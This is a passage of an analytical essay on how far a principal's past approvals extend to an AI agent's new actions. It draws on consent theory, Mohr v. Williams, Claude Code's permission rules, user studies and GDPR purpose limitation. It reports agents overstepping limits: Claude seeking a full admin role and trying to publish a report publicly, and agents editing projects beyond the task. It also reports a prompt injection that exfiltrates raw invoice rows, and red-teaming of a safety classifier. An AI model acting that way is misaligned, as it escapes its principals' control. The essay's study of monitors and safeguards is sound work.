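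By this test, taking a child's organs plausibly requires permission in its own right, however else the act is described. Or suppose the programmer's test file turns out to erase the company's customer records. Running a program on her computer and erasing customer records each require permission, and she gave it only for the first. An act that fits two such descriptions needs permission under both, so a past approval that fits only one is not enough.

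Broad permission need not be careless, however. Manson compares consent to a request for five red apples, which lets the shopkeeper choose which red apples to give but not substitute green ones. Donors to a biobank, a store of samples for future medical research, can permit studies that nobody has designed yet without also permitting the sale of their data or its use by the police.

The test is less helpful with amounts. A $60 order and a $2,500 order both use the office manager's money, so both need her permission for the same reason. On Manson's account, any difference between them would have to come from what the manager intended, and she may have had no intention about large orders when she approved small ones.

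### Intention, communication or evidence

Manson leaves open whether a clinician wrongs a patient by using a Scottish syringe if she has a phobia of Scottish things and does not intend to permit one, but says nothing though she easily could. In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty (2021) argues that the answer to this kind of question depends on evidence about how to interpret the consent. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* sets out this account alongside its two rivals.

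On the intention account, the scope of consent is whatever the person giving it intends to permit. The argument is that consent lets people control what others may do to them, and choosing whether to consent is worth little without choosing what to consent to. In Dougherty's chapter *The Permissive Intention Principle*, such an intention divides possible acts into those the person means to permit and those they don't, so they need not think about each act separately.

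The communication account adds that an act is within the scope of consent only if the person receiving consent correctly interprets the giver as intending to permit it. The rationale is that giving consent lets someone control another's behaviour only if the other person acts because of that consent.

On Dougherty's evidence account, a person consents by deliberately expressing her will about what another may do. Her consent covers an act if the evidence sufficiently supports interpreting her as intending it to apply to that act. Evidence counts only if both people must reasonably accept it as relevant. It can include conventions, earlier dealings and what each knows of the other. It also includes whatever the person receiving consent had a duty to find out, for instance by asking. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be.

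Woodard gives a case on which the accounts disagree. The owner of a summer house lends it to a friend and says, "Please, bring your dog!" She believes the dog is a Golden Retriever, but it is a Labrador, and she privately intends to allow no Labradors. The intention account implies that the friend may not bring the dog, since the owner never meant to permit it. The communication account implies the same, since the friend cannot correctly understand the owner as intending something she doesn't intend. The evidence account implies that the friend may bring the dog, because all the friend's evidence, including the owner's words, suggests that she meant to permit it.

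Two invented variations separate the accounts further.

| What the owner does | Intention | Communication | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "bring your dog" but privately excludes Labradors; the dog is a Labrador | Not permitted | Not permitted | Permitted |
| Is happy for the dog to come but never expresses it | Permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Writes a note permitting the dog, which the friend never opens | Permitted | Not permitted | Permitted |

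The Labrador case supports Dougherty, because nobody could rely on a permission if private reservations could narrow it. For the same reason, the patient who kept quiet about her phobia seems to have no grounds for complaint. The unopened note is a harder case for the evidence account, which counts available evidence even if the person acting is unaware of it. Woodard objects that someone can hardly justify her act by citing consent she did not know about.

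Woodard also objects that Dougherty does not explain why, on the evidence account, a person can permit more than she meant to but cannot consent by accident. The account may confuse what someone permitted with what another person could reasonably think she permitted. A defender of the intention account could say that the friend had no permission to bring the Labrador but was blameless for bringing it. Woodard adds that the evidence account gives little practical guidance. Dougherty tells the reader at the start of each case how finely to divide up the behaviour, but the parties to a real dispute often disagree about how finely to divide it.

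That last complaint is fair, but the evidence account still gives the programmer's agent some guidance. If her task was to repair the login page, the evidence strongly supports the view that her approval covers another run of the same test after each repair. It gives much less support to running other scripts, and almost none to emptying a folder, where a mistake would do more harm. These answers come from the task and the stakes, not from any single level of description. An agent that knows neither the task nor the stakes has good reason to keep to the narrow reading.

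### Surgery on the other ear

Courts have had to decide how broadly to describe what a patient agreed to when a doctor did something close to it. The best-known American case is *Mohr v. Williams*, which the Supreme Court of Minnesota decided in 1905. Anna Mohr consented to an operation on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, her surgeon, Dr Williams, examined both ears, found that the left was in worse condition and that the right did not need surgery, and operated on the left. She sued him for battery, an unlawful touching.

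Described broadly, Williams's operation was what Mohr wanted. She had come to him about her hearing and agreed to ear surgery, and he operated skilfully on the ear that needed it. The judges nevertheless held that he could operate only to the extent of her consent. They accepted that a surgeon who meets an unforeseen danger to life or health during an authorised operation may extend it, but Williams had not found the diseased left ear while operating on the right one. The jury awarded Mohr more than $14,000, but the trial judge ordered a new trial because that sum was excessive, and the court upheld the order.

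The American Law Institute later put the general rule into section 892A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law of civil wrongs. To be effective, consent must be to "the particular conduct, or to substantially the same conduct". If the person limits her consent to a time or a place, it is effective only within those limits.

"Substantially the same" still relies on similarity, and Williams could not have determined from the phrase alone whether the left ear was substantially the same as the right. The judges' reasoning gives the phrase some content. They described a patient who weighs the dangers and risks of a particular operation and then accepts them. Mohr had weighed an operation on one ear, and the other ear had a different disease and different risks. A new brand of scalpel would not have changed anything she had weighed. On this reading, a new act is substantially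 the same if it raises no question that the person did not already face when she said yes. This also explains Manson's syringe and partly explains why amounts matter, since a person can approve $60 without considering the loss of $2,500.

It also implies that a yes given with little thought covers little. Many approvals of software are of this kind.

### How software records an approval

If a user tells a coding agent to stop asking about something, the program has to describe the approved act in a rule precise enough to compare with the next request. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, does this by matching patterns of text. The table shows three rules that would each cover the programmer's command. "Bash" is the program that runs typed commands, and `:*` stands for any continuation.

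| Stored rule | Description it amounts to | Something else it would let through |
|---|---|---|
| `Bash(python tests/test_login.py)` | Running this test file | Running the same file after the agent has rewritten it |
| `Bash(python:*)` | Running any Python command | A one-line Python program that deletes the project |
| `Bash` | Running any command | Uploading the project to a public website |

The middle rule permits nearly anything the user could do, because Python is an *interpreter*, a program that carries out whatever instructions it receives. Even the exact command is less narrow than it looks, because the contents of the file it runs can change while the command stays the same. The patterns can also be too narrow. `Bash(python:*)` does not cover `pytest tests/test_login.py`, so the programmer has to approve again even if that command runs the same test and she would regard the act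 as identical.

Many users choose the broad rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell command by June 2026. It adds that 5% allow any command outright and another 43% have interpreter rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which Anthropic calls essentially equivalent in practice. Anthropic does not specify whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one of these; otherwise, about half did. Either way, many users have rules that seem to limit the agent but barely do.

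Anthropic published these figures to argue for auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks each action in place of the user. The company therefore had a reason to stress how badly manual rules work. But an interpreter rule is equivalent to a general permission regardless of Anthropic's data, and Anthropic has acted on this by making Claude Code ignore such rules while auto mode is on.

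The stored rules determine what the software will stop, but these users may have permitted much less than their rules let through. The programmer who writes `Bash(python:*)` probably has test scripts in mind. On the intention account, her permission extends only to those. On the evidence account, her rule counts for more because she deliberately wrote it out, but an agent that knows she wants help with a login page still has poor grounds for reading it as permission to delete the project.

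Anthropic describes an internal incident with the same structure as the Alder Hey case. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, but auto mode blocked the attempt. The role would have provided the billing access along with control over everything else, just as removing an organ also removes tissue.

### Users who choose the descriptions in advance

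Command patterns are hard to read for people who don't program. A plausible remedy is to let people set rules in ordinary words about consequences they care about. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, from sorting the morning's email to a trip to the airport. The day's goals required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

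One group of 34 approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, a model had decided beforehand which actions could go ahead and referred ten to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

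The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 60% for those who decided every action and 54% for those who had the model's help. After statistical adjustment, the gap between writing rules and deciding every action was 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 32. The gap with the model-assisted group was 14.5 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Completion of the required actions stayed high in all three groups.

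But the rules rarely settled whether an action went ahead. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask" rules. The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions between them. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133, so 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead had a person's explicit approval.

Participants likely chose "ask" so often partly because the descriptions were too broad for any other answer. "Spending money" covered both the airport ride that the task required and the lounge pass that it did not, so "never" would have blocked the ride and "allow" would have let the agent buy the pass. The private-information category contained only overreach, and it received ten of the 16 "never" rules. But participants could not see the day's actions when they chose, so they may simply feel more strongly about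 their private data than about small purchases.

It is harder to explain why the rule-writers approved so often when asked. They approved 67% of the overreach they saw, against 40% among those who decided every action. Part of the gap is selection, because participants who chose "never" were not asked. For reading private messages, 17 of the 23 people who saw the question approved. Among all 35 rule-writers, 19 (54%) let it happen, including two through "allow" rules, compared with 35% of those who decided every action. Perhaps having already set up a safeguard made people less careful when it asked for their approval. Yan compared whole designs, so he could not isolate a cause. He also added some of the 35 after random assignment had ended.

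The results are also a weaker warning than the word "overreach" suggests, because Yan defined it as going beyond the assigned task. A participant may have wanted the assistant to call the airport and confirm the flight, and 30 of the 34 people who decided on every action themselves approved that call. An act that the principal knowingly approves is within her permission even if it is outside the original task. The doubtful cases are the 15 actions that ran under "allow" rules, where somebody had approved a kind of act and the software applied that approval to a particular act the task did not call for.

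Someone must also decide which acts belong in each plain category. Yan built a prototype in which a language model assigns each of the agent's tools to categories from the tool's name and description, without looking at what a particular call would do. In a simulated test, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. When the same model classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five got different action-type labels on different runs. If several rules apply to one act, the prototype follows the most restrictive. This fits Manson's test, under which an act that needs permission under two descriptions is not permitted if the user has refused it under either.

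Other designers have tried to build the rule from an approval the user has just given. Yan describes Conleash, which reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its inputs, and Janus, whose assistant turns one decision into a broader rule. In a trial of Janus with simulated users, a rule that suited one case did not always suit a later one.

Refusals have the same problem. Suppose the programmer refuses a command that would delete a folder. She may dislike that command, or she may want to keep the folder. If the agent assumes she only dislikes the command, it could delete the folder with a Python script, which her rule for Python commands would let it do without asking. She would then lose a folder she may have wanted to keep. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give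 to agents, recommends that tools let people distinguish refusing a single action from ruling out a whole approach.

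## Counterparty, reversibility and context

Every description of an approved act leaves out some of its features. Leaving one out does no harm if the principal would have given the same answer whatever its value. But her answer often depends on who is on the other side of the act, whether anyone can undo it, and the context in which it happens. The effect of one of these features is easiest to see in two acts that match in everything else. (Amount matters too, but it raises problems of its own.)

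### What programmers say they would permit

Salerno and colleagues studied how people weigh such features when a coding agent asks them for permission. They interviewed their 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, usually for 30 to 45 minutes, and stopped when the last two interviews raised nothing new. They then built a survey from the answers. Eight of the 115 respondents had not noticed agents asking for permission, so the other 107 answered the questions about it. These respondents picked from a fixed list the requests they would be more or less likely to grant than others, and those they would never grant.

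| Request or circumstance | Answer | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| The agent works in a controlled or isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| The access has clear bounds | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| The respondent trusts the tool or its vendor | More likely to grant | 57.0% |
| Safeguards constrain risky actions | More likely to grant | 55.1% |
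| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| The request does not fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Administrator ("root") access | Would never grant | 56.1% |
| Deletion | Would never grant | 23.4% |

Respondents' answers depend on more than the type of action. Reading a file is the most acceptable request an agent can make, but most respondents would never let it read a file of passwords or personal messages.

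The percentages are the share of people who ticked an item, so they measure how many people think a feature matters but not how much it would change a decision. Salerno and colleagues relied on self-reports and did not observe respondents or examine their logs. The respondents were unpaid volunteers from professional networks, Reddit and social media, and people with strong views on permissions may have been more likely to take part. People may also state firmer limits than they keep in practice. In Yan's simulated day, most of the rule-writers who were asked let the assistant read private messages. Those messages were invented and the participants were not programmers, so this result doesn't contradict Salerno's, but it is a reason not to treat "never" as a prediction.

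### Who is on the other side

Suppose the office manager has approved many refundable $60 paper orders from supplier A, and the agent now proposes the same order, at the same price and terms, from a supplier she has never heard of. Her earlier approvals may have rested on trust that A would deliver, charge the agreed price and honour the refund, and that trust doesn't carry over to the new supplier. Even the same refund terms protect her less, because she has less reason to expect that the new supplier will honour them.

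Her record gives some evidence of how much the supplier matters to her. She approved refundable orders from both A and B, so she does not insist on A for those. Both of her non-refundable orders were from A, but the agent never proposed any from B, so they don't show whether she would insist on A.

The counterparty matters even more when the agent sends information, since nobody can make a recipient forget it. Programmers "push" new code to a repository, a store of files with a record of every change. Pushing to a private repository shares the code with colleagues, while pushing to a public one shares it with everybody. Anthropic gives this as an example of an act that can be routine or a leak depending on the destination, and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before a push goes ahead.

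The same command can send files to a different audience. A programmer usually types something like `git push origin main`, where "origin" is a nickname for an address stored elsewhere, so the address can change while the command stays the same. The owner of a private repository can also make it public between one push and the next. The command, files and address would then match the approved push, but anyone with an internet connection could see the files, instead of only a few colleagues. An agent that compares only the names of counterparties would miss this.

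Anthropic added the check after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions to see which ones the classifier missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, including whether a repository was public, the state of the user's files and rules about handling data. On separate attacks that Anthropic never saw, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Because Anthropic made the changes together, it is unclear how much of the gain came from knowing who would receive the code.

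Anthropic also describes an incident among its own staff in which an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The description "sharing the report" would have covered both acts. The classifier blocked the second attempt and asked the user what to do.

For users of software agents, the agent's vendor is a counterparty too, because the agent often sends what it reads to the vendor's computers. One of Salerno's interviewees considers where his code goes and whether a company might train models on it. Another is more comfortable if the model runs on her employer's own infrastructure. Either could reasonably let one agent read a file and refuse the same request from another. Most survey evidence on trust concerns the agent or its vendor, so it is of little use for understanding how people choose between outside recipients.

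### Whether anyone can undo the act

When a principal approves a reversible act, she is partly approving a trial. She can still reject the result later if it is bad, so she needs less confidence to say yes.

An invented calculation shows how much less. A lamp costs $60 and is worth $70 to the manager if it suits the office and nothing if it does not. A good purchase therefore gains her $10. Let L be what she loses on a bad one, and p the chance that the lamp will suit. If she cares only about the average result, she should approve when 10p is greater than L(1 − p), which means

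p > L / (10 + L).

If she can return the lamp for $5 in postage, L is 5 and she should approve whenever the chance that the lamp is suitable is above one in three. If she can't return it, L is 60 and the chance has to be above 86%. So her approval of the refundable lamp shows only that she thought it had a better than one-in-three chance of being suitable. Thirty such approvals would show only the same about each lamp. Knowing that she had kept all thirty would be more informative, but a log of approvals does not record that.

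Inferring approval of a refundable purchase from approval of a non-refundable one is much better than inferring the reverse. A manager who approves buying a lamp that can't be refunded would normally approve buying the same lamp with a refund available.

As with counterparties, two commands can look identical and differ in reversibility. `git reset --hard` returns a programmer's files to the last saved version. It destroys little or nothing if she has saved everything, but if she has a day of unsaved changes, they are probably gone for good. Her approval in the first situation is therefore a poor guide to the second. Anthropic's classifier now receives the state of the repository before it decides on such a command.

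People seem to consider reversibility, although Salerno's survey mostly measured this indirectly, through deletion. Of the respondents, 76.6% check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee, whose agent once asked to delete an entire C drive, relies on backups to recover from mistakes and prefers to do any justified deletion himself. Salerno and colleagues point out that deleting something easy to restore is very different from making a permanent change to a system. They suggest that permission prompts show whether and how a user can undo an action.

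A later chance to refuse is only useful if the principal notices in time. The lenders in the Pennsylvania mortgage cases could have stopped their intermediaries at any point, but they did not know that money was missing. A refundable order becomes non-refundable when the return period ends. In the survey, 40.2% of respondents sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring, so they may not notice a mistake until it is too late to fix. Whether an act is reversible therefore depends partly on how closely the principal monitors the agent.

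Being able to undo an act does not give an agent permission to do it. Someone who takes a neighbour's bicycle for an hour and returns it undamaged has still taken it without asking. Reversibility does matter, because a wrong guess about a reversible act does little harm, and on Dougherty's evidence account the amount of evidence needed depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be. An agent choosing between a reversible and an irreversible way to do a permitted task should therefore usually take the reversible one.

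### The task and the setting

If a coding agent asks to delete a folder of old tests, the request makes sense when the programmer told it to clear out unused files but is alarming when she told it to correct a spelling mistake on the login page, even if the folder and its backups are the same in both cases.

One reason is that she approves a step as a means to something, so her reason for approving it no longer applies once the agent has stopped cleaning up. Another is that a request unrelated to the task may be a sign of a problem, such as a mistake by the agent or instructions that an outsider hid in a file it read. Of the survey respondents, 63.6% said they look more closely at unexpected requests, and one interviewee described granting requests that make sense for the task and declining those that seem unrelated.

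The agent can also exceed the task without crossing any limit that the software enforces. One of Salerno's interviewees gave an agent access to a workspace containing several projects and asked it to change one, but it changed others as well. Another gave an agent full permissions and found that it had created extra files and edited the project's introductory notes. Both interviewees had granted more access than the task required, presumably because that was easier than working out a precise limit.

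Setting means where the act takes place. A command that empties a database is harmless on a practice copy and disastrous on the one that holds customers' orders. Programmers often run agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment, and most respondents were more willing to grant requests there. Much of this effect probably comes from reversibility and counterparty, since the user can discard the sandbox and start again, and a sandbox with no outside connection has no counterparty. But setting may also matter on its own, since 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects, where the technical risks can be the same.

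The context of the earlier approvals also matters. Among respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approve by default. One interviewee said he stopped caring once the requests began to look alike, and another often approves without much thought because she is in a hurry. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated clicks on "allow" should not by themselves count as evidence that the user wants the software to make the same decision in future.

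Anthropic's testing supports them. The company paid 1,053 testers to work with a coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was using the result to promote a product that replaces the prompts, so the figures may exaggerate how careless people are with their own computers. The decline within sessions is harder to explain that way, since the stakes were just as low at the start. It suggests that an approval given early in a session is better evidence of what a user wants than one given after dozens of prompts.

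### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Context also includes what the agent has already done. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor.

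Nothing in the request looks wrong, since the user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. If the user had approved the same request every month for a year, with accurate totals in the file, the new one would match all twelve approvals in action, counterparty and file name. Hossain and colleagues call such a request a *cumulative* violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating it to earlier steps. A *local* violation, such as sending money to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

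One study tested how much giving reviewers more information helps. The participants were 80 unpaid volunteers from social media, 20 for each of four versions of the approval prompt. Each participant judged 12 requests, half of them forbidden.

| What the prompt displayed | Forbidden requests approved (of 120) | Legitimate requests approved (of 120) | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 | 110 | 16.3 seconds |
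| The exact details of the action as well | 52 | 108 | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 39 | 105 | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 29 | 103 | 33.2 seconds |

The last version linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in one sentence, such as "this attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor". The reviewer then had to judge whether that broke the instruction.

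Reviewers who had more facts approved fewer forbidden requests, 29 instead of 66. Some of the improvement may be general caution, since they also approved fewer legitimate requests, but that drop was much smaller, from 110 to 103. It is less clear which facts helped. The first two prompts did not include the user's instruction, so a reviewer looking at the auditor request could not have learned from the prompt that raw rows were off limits. The third prompt added the instruction and the history together, so the effect of knowing what the agent had done can't be separated from the effect of being told what the user had forbidden.

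The study also could not establish that the arrangement of the facts matters. Reviewers with the arranged version approved ten fewer forbidden requests than those with the log. After adjustment for task type, workflow length and trial order, the difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, which is compatible with a large benefit or with none. The groups were small, and Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each version. Half the requests in the study were forbidden, but real users face far fewer and may pay less attention as a result.

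Software can do some of the tracing. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file came from. If the agent builds a new file from several old ones, the monitor links it to the origins of all of them. The monitor compares this history with the user's instruction and classifies the request as allowed, forbidden or unknown. It detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 48 without the links between files and 16 without any memory of earlier steps. Without the user's instruction, it detected 30 and raised three times as many false alarms. These were scripted scenarios in which the monitor had access to every step, which real software may not allow.

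A monitor can't rely on ancestry alone. Legitimate summary totals also come from the raw rows, so blocking everything derived from those rows would block the file the user asked for. The monitor also has to track what each step did to the data, such as whether it summed a column or copied it.

If the user approves sending report.csv without knowing what is in it, she has agreed to send the auditor a report. She had already forbidden sending the raw rows, and approving the last step under an innocent description does not lift that restriction. Manson's test has the same result here as it did for the test file that erased customer records.

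### Purpose as a legal test

European data protection law has the most developed rules on the purpose of an act, which is one part of its context. The European Union's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires companies to collect data for specified purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. The Article 29 Working Party, a joint body of national regulators, justified this principle in *European data protection authorities clarify principle of purpose limitation* (2013) on the grounds that people who hand over data usually have expectations about its use, and there is value in honouring them.

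Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists what a company must consider when it wants to use data for a new purpose:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, such as whether it is sensitive
- the possible consequences for the person
- whether there are safeguards, such as encryption

The features in the purchasing example reappear here in a different form. The relationship with the person concerns trust in a particular party, while consequences and safeguards affect how much harm a mistake would do. Recital 50, an explanatory passage in the GDPR reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, relates context to what people can reasonably expect. The list of factors is open-ended and doesn't weight them, so two careful companies could apply it to the same case and disagree.

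The European Commission illustrates the test with a bank that has a contract with a client for an account and a personal loan. After a year, the bank uses the client's data to check whether he qualifies for a better loan and a savings scheme, and informs him. This use is compatible with the original purpose, but the bank needs the client's explicit consent to pass the same data to insurance firms. Because the second use changes both the recipient and the purpose, the example does not show whether a new purpose alone would have required consent.

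European regulators do not use these five factors to extend consent, which limits their value as a test for approvals in general. The bank held the data under a contract. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that instead collected data with the person's consent can't go beyond that consent without a new consent or another legal ground.

The wording of Article 6(4) is less definite than this guidance. As reproduced by the CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection authority, it applies the factors where processing for the new purpose "is not based on the data subject's consent". Those words describe the new use of the data and don't specify how the company obtained it. On a literal reading, a company that had collected data with consent could apply the factors, find the new purpose compatible and use the data without asking for new consent.

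The regulators' answer comes from the rule that consent must be specific to a purpose. Stevens & Bolton's *EDPB guidance on connected cars & personal data* explains how the European Data Protection Board, the successor to the Article 29 Working Party, applied this rule to cars. If a driver has agreed to let the manufacturer collect data about her car for maintenance, the manufacturer still needs her consent before giving the same data to an insurer that wants to profile her driving. Clifford Chance's *The EDPB guidelines on connected cars* adds that the company cannot rely on the compatibility test alone. The Board's reasoning is clearest for the data it was writing about, which comes from devices in cars and already requires consent under a separate law.

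British law makes this distinction in statute. In the United Kingdom's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), Article 8A, which Parliament added in 2025, lists much the same factors as Article 6(4). But if the company collected the data on the basis of consent, a new purpose is compatible only if the person consents again, the company needs the data to comply with data protection principles, or the purpose is one of certain public-interest purposes and the company cannot reasonably be expected to get consent. The ICO's *What does data protection law say about the compatible reuse*, guidance from the British regulator, shows the contrast in a table. Reusing data for scientific research is compatible if the company originally relied on a contract, for example, but consent given for something else does not make it compatible.

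Someone who said yes gets more protection than someone whom the company never asked, because the two cases rest on different grounds. A bank that holds data under a contract does so because the contract requires it, and whether it may do a little more depends on what is reasonable. A company that relies on consent has only the person's decision to rely on, and the ICO requires more because people agreed only to the original purpose. A list of factors can show that a new use is harmless and unsurprising, but not that the person decided to allow it.

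The details may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed a negotiating position on amending the GDPR. An earlier Council draft would count scientific research as a compatible purpose without any further test. These are proposals, and negotiations begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

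The rule fits agents imperfectly. A company that reuses its customers' data usually does so for its own benefit, which is a good reason to be strict with it. An office agent is supposed to work for the manager, who might be annoyed if it asked for a new approval every time the paper was for a different report. The strict rule is most appropriate when the agent or its vendor has something to gain from the new act. In that situation, the American Law Institute also requires the principal to approve either the specific act or acts of a specified type.

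Purpose also has to be recorded before it can limit anything, and the office manager's log omits it. Even a recorded purpose can be too broad to limit much. One consent under the GDPR can cover many operations that serve the same purpose, so a company has an incentive to state a broad one. Regulators usually reject phrases such as "improving users' experience" as too vague. An agent that files every order under "keeping the office running" faces no similar check.

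## Why many small approvals need not cover a large act

Suppose the office manager's next order differs from earlier ones only in price. The supplier, terms and purpose are the same, but it costs $2,500, and the most she has ever approved is $400. An agent that didn't check the price would place the order without asking.

Past approvals tend to be mostly for cheap orders, which a principal has the least reason to refuse. Several separate arguments suggest that such approvals need not extend to expensive orders, though each depends on its own assumptions. The approvals still give the agent some reason to place an expensive order. A principal who has approved 40 orders in a row presumably trusts the agent's judgement about what the office needs, and a higher price doesn't make that judgement worse.

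### What approvals reveal about the principal's limit

Suppose a manager approves every order up to a fixed limit of T dollars and refuses every order above it. If she has approved 40 orders, the largest for $400, the agent learns only that T is at least $400. The other 39 approvals add nothing because those orders were for $400 or less. She would approve a $2,500 order only if T is at least $2,500, and her past approvals don't show whether it is.

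The agent can still estimate her answer if it has some idea of how common high limits are. Suppose that limits follow a *power law*, a pattern that fits many quantities with a few very large values, such as personal wealth. The share of managers whose limit is at least t dollars is then proportional to 1/tᵃ, where a higher exponent a makes high limits rarer. At a = 1, limits of $2,000 or more are half as common as limits of $1,000 or more. If m is the largest amount the manager has approved and M is the new amount, the chance that her limit reaches M is

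(1/Mᵃ) / (1/mᵃ) = (m/M)ᵃ.

For $400 and $2,500, the chance is 16% at a = 1 and 40% at a = 0.5. The number of approvals does not appear in the formula, so four thousand approvals of up to $400 would give the same result as a single approval of $400. If the manager keeps a separate limit for supplier B, where her largest approval was $50, the chance at a = 1 falls to 2%.

The weak point is the exponent, which the agent can't work out from one manager's approvals. It would have to look at the limits of other managers, and it would get different exponents from managers in the same firm, managers of small offices and everyone who uses the same software. The agent would therefore still face the reference-class problem, but in choosing which managers to compare instead of which orders.

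The power law may also be wrong. It treats an increase from $4 to $25 the same as one from $400 to $2,500, though few offices care about the difference between $4 and $25. Companies also tend to set limits at round figures. If every limit in a firm is either $500 or $5,000, a $400 approval rules out neither, and the chance that the manager would approve $2,500 is the share of managers with the higher limit.

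Real managers are also less consistent than this one. Suppose she has a sharp limit but lets through one over-limit order in five because she is in a hurry, and that no manager's limit is below $100. With a = 1, a single approval at $400 now gives only a 10% chance that her limit reaches $2,500, since the approval may have been a slip. More approvals at $400 make it less likely that they were all slips, which raises the chance back towards 16% but never above it.

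The result is different if she has no sharp limit and simply becomes less willing as the price rises. Let T now be the price at which she approves half the time, and let her chance of approving an order at price x be

1 / (1 + (x/T)ᵏ),

where a larger k means a steeper fall. At k = 2, a manager whose T is $800 approves 80% of $400 orders and 9% of $2,500 orders. Such a manager would probably have refused at least one of thirty $400 orders, so thirty approvals in a row suggest that T is well above $800. The table gives the chance that T is at least $2,500, with a = 1 throughout.

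| How the manager decides | 1 approval at $400 | 10 approvals at $400 | 30 approvals at $400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp limit | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Sharp limit, with one slip in five | 10% | 16% | 16% |
| Steep decline (k = 10) | 16% | 21% | 24% |
| Gradual decline (k = 2) | 10% | 51% | 78% |

The number of approvals can matter a lot, but only if the principal's willingness fades slowly, and mainly for approvals near the top of the range. Thirty approvals at $60 would give the gradual manager only a 15% chance. In the example's log, one order certainly cost $400, but the others may have been much cheaper. The calculation also assumes that she considers each order afresh. A manager who has stopped reading the requests, like Anthropic's testers late in a session, could approve thirty in a row whatever her limit.

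### A larger stake can make a good deal unacceptable

A manager can also think equally well of a small deal and a large one but accept only the small one. Economists explain this with *utility*, a measure of how much a person values having a given sum of money. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption, doubling your money adds the same utility whether you start with $1,000 or $1 million, and losing half of it takes away that same amount.

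Take a principal with $10,000 and logarithmic utility. She can put any stake s into a deal that has a 98% chance of gaining 3% of the stake and a 2% chance of losing all of it. She accepts if

0.98 × ln(10,000 + 0.03s) + 0.02 × ln(10,000 − s) > ln(10,000).

She accepts the deal at $25 and at $5,000 but refuses it at $6,000, with the switch coming at about $5,540. The deal earns an average of 0.94 cents per dollar at every size, so refusing it at $6,000 gives up an average profit of about $56. But a loss at that size would take 60% of everything she has. Someone who had seen her approve the deal a thousand times at $25, and knew that the odds were always the same, would still be wrong to conclude that she would take it at any size.

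This argument does not settle whether the manager would accept the $2,500 order. A principal with $10,000 would accept a $2,500 stake, but one with $4,000 would refuse it because it is more than 55% of her money. Both accept everything up to $400, so an agent that sees only the approvals cannot tell them apart. It also needs to know how much the principal can afford to lose. In an office, that amount may have little to do with the company's total wealth. The manager may care about what is left of her quarterly budget, or about how large a loss she could explain to her boss.

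The calculation also relies on her aversion to risk. A principal who cares only about average profit would accept the deal at every size. The calculation uses the same odds for every order size, which probably makes large orders look safer than they are, since a dishonest supplier has more to gain from them.

### Small orders give the principal a chance to stop

A hundred orders of $25 cost the same as one order of $2,500, but the manager can see how each small order turns out before she approves the next. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the supplier is a fraud who takes the money and delivers nothing, and that the first loss reveals this. She would then lose at most $25 on the small orders, so their expected loss is 0.02 × $25 = $0.50. The single order has an expected loss of 0.02 × $2,500 = $50.

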